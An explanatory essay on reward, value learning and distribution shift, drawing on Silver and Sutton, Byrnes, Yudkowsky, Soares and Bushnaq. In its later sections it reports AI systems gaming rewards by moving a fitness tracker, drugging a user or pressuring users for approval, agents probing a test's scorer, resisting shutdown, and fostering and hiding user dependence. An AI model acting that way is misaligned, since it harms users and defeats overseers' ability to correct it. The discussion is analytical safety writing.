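# Can an agent learn the value of its own actions without external feedback under distribution shift?

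## Rewards, values and feedback: what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. It acts, the world changes, and a number called the reward scores the step. Over many steps, the agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Such programs have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, chess and Go, where the rules determine who wins. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast such closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, with open-ended problems in the real world, which seem to have many rewards, none of them well defined.

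In the open-ended case, somebody has to decide what counts as success. Researchers disagree about whether an agent could learn this for itself from the results of its actions, and whether its conclusions would still hold after its circumstances changed. They disagree partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Value" has an exact technical sense in reinforcement learning as well as its everyday one, and "feedback" can mean a thermometer reading or a person's opinion.

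### How an agent learns the value of an action

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the usual formal picture. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is the information about its situation that it can act on. It picks an *action*, receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of picking each available action in each state.

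For example, a household robot might spend its first year in a flat with one adult tenant. Its state is what its camera and joint sensors register about where objects are, where the robot is and what it is holding. Its actions include picking up a jacket and carrying it to the wardrobe. The designers have set the reward to 1 whenever the camera registers that an object from the floor is in its storage place, and to 0 for every other step.

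Training does not push the robot towards the largest immediate reward. It pushes towards the largest *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. The *value function*, also called the critic, is the agent's learned estimate of the return from a state, or from a particular action in that state, if the agent then follows its current policy.

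Reward and value can differ even in a simple case. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which a program moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, losing 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square earns 10 and leaving another earns 5. With γ at 0.9, the first square has a value of only 8.8, because the program lands near the edge afterwards and will probably hit it. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the program has a fair chance of reaching one of the special squares again from where it lands.

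Nobody has to supply the agent with these values. It can work them out by temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each estimate by means of the one that comes after it. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a, receives the reward r, and arrives in a state s′, where its next action is a′. It then makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

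The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and one made a step later with more information. The step size α (alpha) sets the fraction of that difference that the agent adds to the old estimate in each update.

For example, the robot stands over a jacket on the floor and estimates the value of picking it up at 0.2. It picks the jacket up and receives a reward of 0, since the jacket is not yet in the wardrobe. The next action is to carry it there, which the robot values at 0.8 from earlier attempts. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the better-informed figure for picking up is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, so the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46. The robot then puts the jacket in the wardrobe and receives a reward of 1, which ends the job. Its estimate for carrying rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. After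 enough jackets, the estimates settle at 1 for carrying and 0.9 for picking up.

Picking up a jacket never earns a reward itself, and no person ever rated it, yet the robot learns its correct value. The reward in that first correction was 0, so the correction came entirely from another of the robot's own estimates. In this limited sense an agent does learn from itself, but the estimates all depend on the reward of 1 that the camera gives at the end. If someone unplugged the camera and the robot went on learning with a reward of 0 at every step, the same rule would halve the estimated value of carrying at each repetition, and the estimated value of picking up would then fall too.

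### Expected reward and desirability

The arithmetic above estimates how much reward the agent should expect after an action, and with enough experience the estimate is good. Whether the reward is worth collecting is a separate question, though the word "value" tends to blur the two. *Desirability* is how good an outcome is by the standard the agent is meant to serve, whether or not any reward measures it. If the designers had mistakenly given a reward of 1 for every object that landed on the floor, the same corrections would have taught the robot to empty wardrobes, and its value function would still have been accurate.

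The textbook account leaves this second question to the designer. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". For example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Errors can be subtler. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. The designer wanted a quick escape, but escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed.

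Writers on AI safety draw a similar distinction. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* separates the specification problem, which is defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system, from the problem of computing that behaviour. Using a classification from the AI company DeepMind, it also distinguishes the design specification, roughly the goal that the designers build in, from the ideal specification, roughly the goal that they have in mind. To show that specification is a problem in its own right, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and watch what they do. Even then, someone has to say how to work out from the data what the person cares about. In the robot example, the reward of 1 per stored object is a design specification, while a home that suits the people in it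 is closer to the ideal specification.

### Where feedback comes from

*External feedback* is any evaluative signal that comes from outside the agent's own model. There are several kinds, and the arguments depend on which kind a writer means.

A *grounded signal* is a quantity measured in the world that serves as reward. Silver and Sutton suggest resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and tensile strength for an agent searching for a stronger material. Their other examples include cost, hunger, profit, likes and energy consumption. A signal is grounded because of where it comes from, whether or not more of it is better.

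Automatic checks are a kind of feedback similar to grounded signals. A program tests the agent's output against a rule that someone set in advance, such as whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. The two kinds overlap, and an exam result could count as either, but a check usually gives a clear verdict on a narrow question, while grounded signals are noisy measurements of something broader.

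Human feedback consists of people's ratings, comparisons, corrections or instructions. Silver and Sutton distinguish feedback given before an action has had its effect from feedback given afterwards. They use the term prejudgement for the first kind, such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. They count a person's report that the cake was good as grounded, because that person has eaten it and is describing a consequence.

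*Internal feedback* is a training signal computed from the agent's own outputs. For example, a model might answer the same question twenty times and treat the most frequent answer as correct, or it might be rewarded for being confident. The signal doesn't depend on any outside measurement, test or person, so learning from it alone is the strictest reading of "without external feedback".

Whether innate rewards count as external feedback depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. A toddler who touches a hot stove needs no teacher, and the pain arises inside her own body. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. That includes muscles, bones and sense organs, as well as the machinery that computes reward, even though it sits within the body. By this rule, pain is external feedback, since the part of the child that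 learns did not produce it and cannot switch it off. If we draw the boundary at the skin instead, the child has found out for herself what is bad. The two descriptions agree on the facts, but they make animals look like evidence for opposite conclusions about whether an agent can learn without external feedback.

### How language models learn

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and their training combines several of these signals. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is either the next piece of text or a whole answer, depending on how finely actions are divided.

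The first stage is pretraining. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of human writing, adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. They don't reward the model for good behaviour at this stage, but it learns from what people write, which includes a great deal about what is good and bad.

A later stage commonly uses human feedback. People compare answers from the model, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This lets developers use the reward model in place of human raters to score a very large number of answers that no rater has read.

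Training on checkable answers replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final line of a calculation with the known solution. For example, AlphaProof is a system that proves mathematical theorems. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Such a checker determines whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

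### What can change

After a year the tenant gives the robot to her sister, who has a fifteen-month-old child. The robot now faces *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it meets. The term covers at least four separate kinds of change.

The robot now faces new states, because the floor has toy bricks on it and sometimes a child. Temporal-difference learning has a mathematical guarantee in simple cases, but the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and in the flat the robot never acted with a child in the room. If the robot stores its estimates in a table, it will have no useful entry for such a state, while a neural network will return a figure extrapolated from states with jackets and shoes.

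The dynamics may also change, so that a familiar action has an unfamiliar result. In the flat, an object put in its box stayed there, but in the new home it may be back on the floor within five minutes. Further experience can correct for this change, because the robot's predictions fail and the errors show up in its updates.

A change in the link between signal and desirability is harder to notice. The camera counts stored objects as before, but the robot now earns 1 for clearing away a tower that the child is still building, and another 1 for putting a dropped coin in its usual place, an open dish within the child's reach. The robot receives the rewards it expects, so its temporal-difference errors stay close to zero. Nothing in its experience marks the coin as a danger, and two reward rules that agreed about everything in the flat could disagree about the coin.

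Finally, the agent's own learning can open new options. After some weeks, the robot discovers that it can tip over the toy box and earn a reward of 1 for each toy it puts back. The house is the same as the day before, but the robot has become more skilled. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means collecting the reward in a way its designer did not want.

Not everyone would count that last case as a shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for a change in one of five mechanisms that generate the agent's experience: the states it starts from, its observations, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. They exclude ordinary updates to the agent's policy, but note that other researchers use the term when an updated policy leads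 an agent away from the data it learned on. The wider usage is safer for the present question, because a robot that has learned to tip over toy boxes is in situations its old values never covered, whatever the cause.

The changed link also fits their scheme poorly because their description of a single step includes the state, observation, action, next state and reward, but no term for desirability. The scheme can therefore represent a camera that starts to miscount, but not a correct count that no longer means what it used to. *What is ambitious value learning?* mentions a related problem, that a learned utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) can become invalid under distributional shift, but lists it among the practical difficulties it can ignore by assuming unlimited data. A commenter on the essay objected that unlimited data would not remove this problem, because people with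 different experiences end up with different values, so the standard can change too.

Shifts also differ in timing. The robot's move happens between training and use, whereas the child learns to walk, then climb, then open drawers while the robot is working. Success against one shift is weak evidence of success against another, so anyone who calls an agent's values "robust" needs to specify the shift. When Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world, the algorithms' ranking depended on which mechanism had been altered.

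### Three answers

One answer is that experience provides its own rewards, in the form of many measurable consequences. On this view, an agent that learns from them, with modest steering from its users, can find out what serves their goals better than a human judge could tell it in advance. A second answer is that experience corrects beliefs but not values, because events eventually contradict a false prediction, while an agent can successfully pursue the wrong aim forever without encountering evidence against it. A third is that value judgements are easy to learn and generalize widely, so a capable model can learn what people count as good from a moderate amount of human evidence and apply it sensibly in situations it was never shown.

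## The view that experience supplies its own rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the fullest case for the view that experience supplies its own rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning in 1988. Game-playing programs could discover knowledge that no person had given them, and Silver and Sutton argue that the success of language models has drawn researchers away from this ability. They want to recover it for open-ended problems, which requires rewards based on more than a human rater's opinion of an agent's plans.

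### The ceiling on human judgement

Suppose a health assistant proposes an unusual exercise plan that would work better than the standard one. An expert thinks it looks wrong and gives it a low rating, and training then makes the assistant less likely to propose similar plans. Nobody has tried the plan, so the expert never sees the results that might have changed their mind. Silver and Sutton conclude that rating actions before seeing their results usually limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Board games avoid this limit because the result of the game supplies the reward. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games.

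People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, so a rater can help train an agent that is better than the rater. But judging an idea before it is tried fails when its merit shows only in its results, as with a new drug or material, and these are the ideas that interest Silver and Sutton most.

Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from human experts in the past. If trained 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical event by the spirits in things, and if trained 300 years ago, it might have used Newton's mechanics. In either case it would have inherited its teachers' mistakes. People corrected such mistakes by testing their ideas against the world, and in Silver and Sutton's view an agent has to do the same. Their example is about physics, where a failed prediction can expose a false belief, and critics doubt that anything similar exposes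 a bad aim.

Both men have repeated the argument since. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and quoted his wish for AI systems that "figure things out for themselves". Sutton presented the chapter's ideas in a talk posted by the Canadian research institute Amii as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Uzwyshyn's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* reports that at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling across a playroom to examine toys, and argued that AI research still cannot reproduce this way of gaining knowledge. The video shows the baby finding out what she could do with a rattle, but not where her interest in rattles came from.

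"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, made an earlier and bolder claim of the same kind. Its thesis, as Sutton quotes it in a set of lecture slides, is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The reasoning is that even a simple goal demands many skills in a complicated enough world. For example, an agent rewarded only for a shop's profit might have to learn to forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers and keep accounts. The hypothesis concerns how an agent becomes capable, and if almost any reward would do, it doesn't help in choosing one. Silver and Sutton accept in the later chapter that an agent pursuing a single signal does not seem like one people could steer towards whatever they want, and they propose a scheme to address this.

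### How a user's goal becomes a reward

The scheme starts from the many signals an agent could measure. Besides those already mentioned, Silver and Sutton's many other examples include error rates, productivity, sales, income, crop and other yields, climate metrics, pleasure and pain. One could build a separate agent for each signal, but serving a particular user requires selecting the relevant signals and combining them. Silver and Sutton suggest doing this with a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If the user asks to become fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If she asks for help with Spanish, it might return her exam results.

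The chapter describes this in words. In a simple version, the reward would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

Each signal is a change from the user's starting point, measured on a common scale. Suppose the network first sets the weights at 0.6 for steps, 0.2 for sleep and 0.2 for resting heart rate, where a lower heart rate counts as a gain. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which advice earns the most reward. Late-evening runs raise the step score by 0.5, lower the sleep score by 0.4 and lower the heart rate by 0.1, for a reward of 0.30 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.24. Lunchtime walks raise the step score by 0.3, do not change the sleep score and lower the heart rate by 0.1, for a reward of 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. The agent therefore recommends the runs.

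After two weeks the user reports that she is exhausted. Her report doesn't rate any single piece of advice. It goes to the upper level of the scheme, which adjusts the weights so that the behaviour they produce will satisfy her better. With new weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the runs earn −0.03 and the walks earn 0.11, so the agent changes its advice. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation:

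- lower level: given the weights w, learn the policy π(w) with the highest expected return;
- upper level: choose w so that the user is as satisfied as possible with the results of π(w).

Most of the learning happens at the lower level, where measurements arrive continuously and nobody has to judge them. The upper level needs only an occasional report. Silver and Sutton say that this could allow a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

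Both levels depend on external feedback. Silver and Sutton claim only that measured consequences can replace most of the work that raters do now, provided that users can correct the choice of measurements. They don't claim that an agent could work out what is desirable by itself. In a footnote, they allow that the user's feedback could count as the agent's one real reward, with the weighted signals as an internal reward that the agent builds to earn it.

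They also think the scheme would cope better with distribution shift than a fixed system does. An agent that keeps learning can work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic, and it might notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change course. Their example of a faulty reward is the well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them, and they add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in.

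The scheme helps the household robot in its new home. If the robot clears away the child's half-built tower, her crying can reveal the mistake that the camera misses, as long as the reward network receives the crying as a signal or a parent passes on the complaint.

### Learning from consequences without a reward

Many tasks provide no usable reward signal. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether each field was right. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how agents can learn from such environments, and its results are some of the best evidence that an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions even when nobody scores them.

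Zhang and colleagues began with expert demonstrations, records of what a competent person or program did in each state. Plain imitation trains a language model to repeat those actions without showing it what happens when it does something else. So they had the model propose several alternative actions in each state, carried them out, and recorded the state that followed. They used these new records in two ways.

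In the first method, *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action. On a flight-booking site, for instance, it might learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date. The researchers then train it on the expert's actions as usual.

In the other method, *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own alternative, then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. Suppose a shopper has a budget of $20, the expert clicks on a blue shirt at $15, and the model's alternative was a red shirt at $30. The model would write that the red shirt exceeds the budget. The model then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

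Zhang and colleagues tested three small models in eight environments, and both methods beat imitation in every case. In three of the environments, they also tested the models on tasks outside the training set. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for the search questions, where they measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

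| Tasks | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, as in training | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Household tasks, outside training | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Tool use, as in training | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tool use, outside training | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Search questions, as in training | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Search questions, outside training | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

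In the household tests, the gain from world modelling was almost three times as large outside the training set as inside it. The gain in tool use was about one percentage point, and the model still failed more than nine times in ten. The researchers changed the situations in these tests, for example by taking away a tool the model expected to have, but kept the same definition of success. The results show that knowledge of consequences carries over to new states, but the tests don't measure whether an agent would notice that its aim no longer suited the situation.

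In a simulated online shop, self-reflection, in which the model explained the expert's actions after seeing the consequences of alternatives, raised its success rate from 47.3% to 58.2%. When the model wrote explanations without trying any alternatives, the rate fell to 25.0%. The methods also needed fewer demonstrations. In the shop, they beat imitation trained on the full set while using only an eighth of it.

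The agent learned without reward, but it relied on expert demonstrations to determine which results were good. World modelling teaches the model what each action leads to, and the subsequent training on expert actions teaches it which one to choose. Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action is better and prompts the model only to explain why. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when they generated many alternatives per state, some of them would also have succeeded, which weakened the contrast the model was supposed to explain.

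### Agents that score their own steps

Several systems from 2026 come closer to an agent that supplies its own reward. An agent that takes thirty steps and then fails receives a single 0, which doesn't show which steps were mistakes. These systems therefore have the agent grade its own steps along the way.

In Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, the agent labels its latest step positive, neutral or negative before it acts again. It reads the label as advice for its next action. The label also becomes a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1, which the researchers add to the environment's own reward, typically 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing:

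R = R_env + λ × (sum of the agent's marks)

The coefficient λ sets how much the marks count, and the results depended heavily on its timing. In the simulated shop, the smallest model had a success rate of 32.0% when trained on the environment's reward alone. When the agent used its labels only as advice, the rate was 49.2%. When the marks also counted as reward from the start, it dropped to 39.7%. The best result, 56.3%, came from keeping λ at 0 for the first 40 of 100 training steps, raising it to 1, and later returning it to 0.

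Caution seems to have been necessary because an episode in the shop can last 15 steps. At λ = 1, an agent that approved of everything it did could collect 1.5 from its own marks while failing, whereas the environment gives 1 for a success. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for fading the marks out at the end, which is that keeping them in the reward would pull the agent away from the task. The environment's feedback stays in the reward throughout.

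*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a pull. An agent had to cook a meal in a house described in text, and after each episode it marked every action as useful (1) or not (−1). It marked one action, checking what it was carrying, as useful too often, in 81% of cases. Before training, this action made up 8.51% of the agent's actions. After training on the environment's reward plus the agent's own uncorrected marks, it made up 24.28%.

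To correct this, Yao and colleagues added a reward for honest marking, which compares the share of steps the agent approved of with the score it achieved. The agent receives the full reward if the two differ by at most 0.1, and the minimum if they differ by 0.6 or more. With this correction, inventory checks fell to 14.34% of actions, and success on unseen tasks was 28.90%, compared with 25.61% for the uncorrected marks and 24.48% for the environment's reward alone. So even the uncorrected marks contained some useful information. When the researchers reversed the marks, success fell to 0.24%, even though the agent still received the environment's reward.

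In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use self-assessment more sparingly. Their agent estimates how much of the task it completed and earns a bonus only if the estimate exceeds its best average success rate so far on that task. It still receives the external reward for success, and in one version it also earns a reward for correctly predicting whether it succeeded.

All three systems use the agent's judgement to work out which steps helped towards a goal, while the environment determines whether the agent reached it. Dividing the work this way is useful, but it falls far short of the agent choosing its own goals. Training on a model's confidence in its own answers, with no outside check, is a different method and gives different results.

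### Choosing a signal, and gaming it

Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on the choice of signals. Their list mixes quantities that people usually want more of, such as yields, with others they want less of, such as error rates, and no measurement can settle which is which. More sleep is good for a tired parent but may be a symptom in someone who already sleeps eleven hours. Turning "improve my fitness" into a reward requires value judgements about which quantities count, whether more or less of each is better, and how much of one is worth giving up for another. The reward network would make these judgements, but the chapter doesn't say what it would learn them from before the user's first complaint. A language model could offer a sensible first guess, because it is trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by fitness, but then the judgement would come from human writing.

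Even when reward signals are chosen sensibly, a capable agent can raise them in ways the user didn't intend. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies this kind of reinforcement learning agent, gives examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of AI. But he points out that "steps taken" in the fitness example might mean the steps that a wearable tracker registers, and an agent could raise that number by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could raise "sleep duration" by drugging her. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

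These are cases of specification gaming. More experience would only make the agent more confident in its plan, because the shaker brings more reward than a walk.

Silver had already responded to this kind of worry in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that the user would report her discomfort, and a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect her distress and choose a different combination of signals. In the tracker case, she would complain that her tracker was gone, and the upper level would reduce the weight on steps or look for a better measure of exercise. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

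Byrnes replies that the user's feedback is another signal the agent can game. If reports of satisfaction raise the reward, an agent can get more reward by pressuring the user into giving them, or by exploiting a quirk in how the system records them. He pictures the upper level as two buttons, "good" and "bad", which adjust the weights on a hundred measurements. He argues that if a powerful agent would do something terrible under every setting of the weights, a clever way of choosing one doesn't help.

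The strength of this objection depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only sends messages cannot get hold of the tracker, and a user would catch a clumsy robot trying to. Byrnes himself says that the usual remedy of watching the agent, changing the reward and training again works today and will keep working for a while. In a comment under his essay, he expected it to deal with the lying and cheating seen in the language models of that time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent will then plan around it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This was an evaluation, so it doesn't prove that training gave them that aim.

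Neither side has tested the two-level scheme. Silver and Sutton offer it as a sketch. Byrnes supports his claim that every setting is dangerous with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function that he cannot game. This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof. He believes that a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

The scheme can also fail with an agent that isn't cunning. After the robot puts the dropped coin in the open dish, the parents see a tidy floor and report that they are satisfied. Neither level of the scheme has anything to correct until the child finds the coin.

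## The view that the world corrects beliefs but not values

Putting the coin in the open dish gave the robot no reason to act differently next time. Suppose it had instead put the coin on a shelf that it wrongly believed to be level. The coin would have rolled off, and the robot would have found it on the floor again and learned that the shelf slopes. Several writers on AI safety think this difference holds in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

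1. If an agent has a false belief, some of its predictions and plans will fail. It can notice these failures by its own standards, because it does not get what it wants.
2. If an agent has a mistaken value, its plans can succeed by its own standards, so no failure reveals the mistake.
3. Without outside help, an agent repairs only those faults that it can notice and that its current aims give it a reason to repair.
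4. Therefore, an agent left to itself will tend to repair its beliefs and skills but not its aims.

A "value" in this argument is a final aim, something the agent wants for its own sake. It does not mean the value function of reinforcement learning, which experience does correct. A final aim is "mistaken" if it differs from the standard the agent ought to serve. Many things people call values are means to something else, and these count as beliefs here. For example, someone who wants a promotion because she thinks it will make her happy can find out that it doesn't.

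The world does not correct every false belief. An agent that wrongly believes a door is locked may never try the handle, and a belief about a distant galaxy may never affect anything the agent does. But an agent that keeps acting on a false belief keeps risking a failure that would expose the error.

### Two versions from 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He says that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, and that even a simple training process will push a system towards it. If the system has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A fault in how the system forms beliefs also makes its predictions worse, so gradient descent can repair it. Gradient descent trains a neural network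 by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

Yudkowsky thinks nothing similar narrows down a system's aims, because many different aims are stable when an agent reflects on them. For example, an agent that wants paperclips can ask whether it should keep wanting them. It will decide to keep the aim, since giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. An agent that wants people to flourish can reason in the same way and keep its own aim. Neither agent has made a logical or factual error.

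Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and in doing so it produced both human intelligence and human desires. Humans later used that intelligence to reach the Moon, but they did not come to want as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning how well its aims match the ones its developers intended.

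Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the same claim in a post that year. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because systems trained on many different tasks learn the same lessons about how to reason accurately and plan. But he says the well has "a free parameter", the system's goal, so a system can slide all the way in with any goal. Soares points out that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they aren't eager to stop enjoying food and eat only as much as would maximise the number of their descendants.

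Soares also predicts that greater capability will damage alignment that seemed to work before. For example, developers might train a system to let its operators switch it off. As the system gets better at planning, it may predict that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its aims, which gives it a reason to resist. This prediction goes beyond the numbered argument, which implies only that mistaken aims will tend to stay as they are. Soares says he is summarising his position here rather than arguing for it in full.

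The comparison with evolution shows that an intelligent species can understand what shaped its desires and feel no need to make them match it. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to AI systems, because it is a single case and natural selection could not look ahead, test its results and change its method. Soares accepts that people have a better chance because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI systems, though he does not think the proposals he has seen are enough.

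### Logarithms and dependence

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, restated the argument in August 2026 in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which he wrote at Goodfire AI. He doesn't claim the argument is original, but he uses two imagined cases to describe how self-correction would work in more detail than Yudkowsky or Soares do.

In one case, a model's training data happen to contain many logarithm problems whose answers start with the digit 2. The model learns a sound method for calculating logarithms, but also a habit of putting a 2 at the front. Later it has to write a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. Suppose the program needs the base-ten logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70, and the habit turns this into 2.70. That is the logarithm of about 500, so the program is using a number ten times too small. The code might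 fail to run, the simulated bridge might behave absurdly, or the result might conflict with another calculation. The model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring its initial guess.

The goal of producing a working program was enough for the model to correct its habit, without anyone telling it that the habit was bad. The same correction would happen if the model had a sinister purpose, because someone who wants to bring down a bridge also needs the right logarithms.

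In the other case, developers try to teach a model to be nice, but their raters sometimes reward flattery as well. The model develops a desire to do what seems nice and a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it when it can. Bushnaq thinks that if the model later noticed the second desire in its own behaviour, by default it would not try to correct it.

Suppose a user has started to cancel evenings with friends to talk to the model. By the model's standards, its plan has worked, and there is no wrong calculation or crashed program to signal a mistake. The model might still decide that it dislikes the desire behind the plan and try to drop it, but it might equally decide that it dislikes being nice, or combine the two into a new trait. Bushnaq argues that the model's existing desires will determine which of these it does, because it has nothing outside itself to compare them with.

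Both faults come from flaws in the training data, and in both cases the model has learned part of what its developers intended. But a wrong logarithm interferes with almost any goal, while a goal of making users dependent interferes only with goals that conflict with it. Such a conflict could arise in Bushnaq's example, where the model also has the goal of seeming nice. If the user's friends call it manipulative, it will no longer seem nice, but it could solve this problem either by ending the manipulation or by hiding it better.

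Bushnaq gives a similar pair of examples from humans. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers, but now it may surge during a maths test and make a student do worse, so students who want to pass try to calm down. Sexual desire helped our ancestors have children, and contraception has weakened that connection, but most people who use contraception don't see this as a fault in themselves that they need to fix.

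Bushnaq adds that a model can correct its skills only if its flaws are small enough to leave it able to think clearly. He also argues that almost any training improves general ability, even training that goes wrong. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn a great deal. Improving a model's values, by contrast, requires training that rewards precisely those values, and Bushnaq suspects that developers will often reward something slightly different. For example, a model that really cared about people might spend part of its maths training wondering whether this was the best use of its time, and so lose out to a more single-minded one.

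These thought experiments make it plausible that the two kinds of fault behave differently, but they can't show how often training leaves a model with a bad final aim, or how serious such an aim would be.

### Watching a queue and reversing a chess program

Steven Byrnes gives an everyday example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. You see a man called Ahmed wait in a queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream, and nobody minds. You have learned that you could join the queue too, what would happen if you did, and something about what Ahmed wants. But none of this makes you want to join unless you already want ice cream or something else the queue could get you.

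Most people would feel a slight pull towards the queue anyway, and a stronger one if they admired Ahmed. This looks like learning what to want by watching others. Byrnes attributes it to innate social drives, which make people want to fit in and follow norms for their own sake. Without such drives, he argues, an agent could understand other people perfectly and remain indifferent to them. For example, a hunter works out what a deer wants in order to kill it.

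Byrnes makes an exception for language models. When a model learns in pretraining that people tend to write a certain thing in a certain context, it becomes more likely to write the same thing, even without any prior wish to imitate them. For this reason, Byrnes thinks a chatbot's kindness is some evidence that it will stay kind. His argument still applies to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement learning, and increasingly to language models as their developers use more of it. But even a chatbot's good behaviour comes from what people wrote, not from the model learning what its actions lead to.

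His other illustration, from an exchange with a critic, is AlphaZero. Its reward for chess is simple, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but after training it has extremely complicated preferences about which positions are good. If its designers had reversed the sign of the reward, it would have learned very different preferences.

Suppose the program wins 70% of games from a certain position, loses 20% and draws 10%. With no discounting, the position has a value of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If we reverse the reward, the same results have a value of −0.5, and with further training the program would start playing to get checkmated. The rules of chess would be unchanged, so the same moves would still lead to the same positions. A program could predict all of this and still have no basis for ranking positions until its designers gave it a reward. Proofs about which reward functions are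 consistent with the same observations make this dependence formal.

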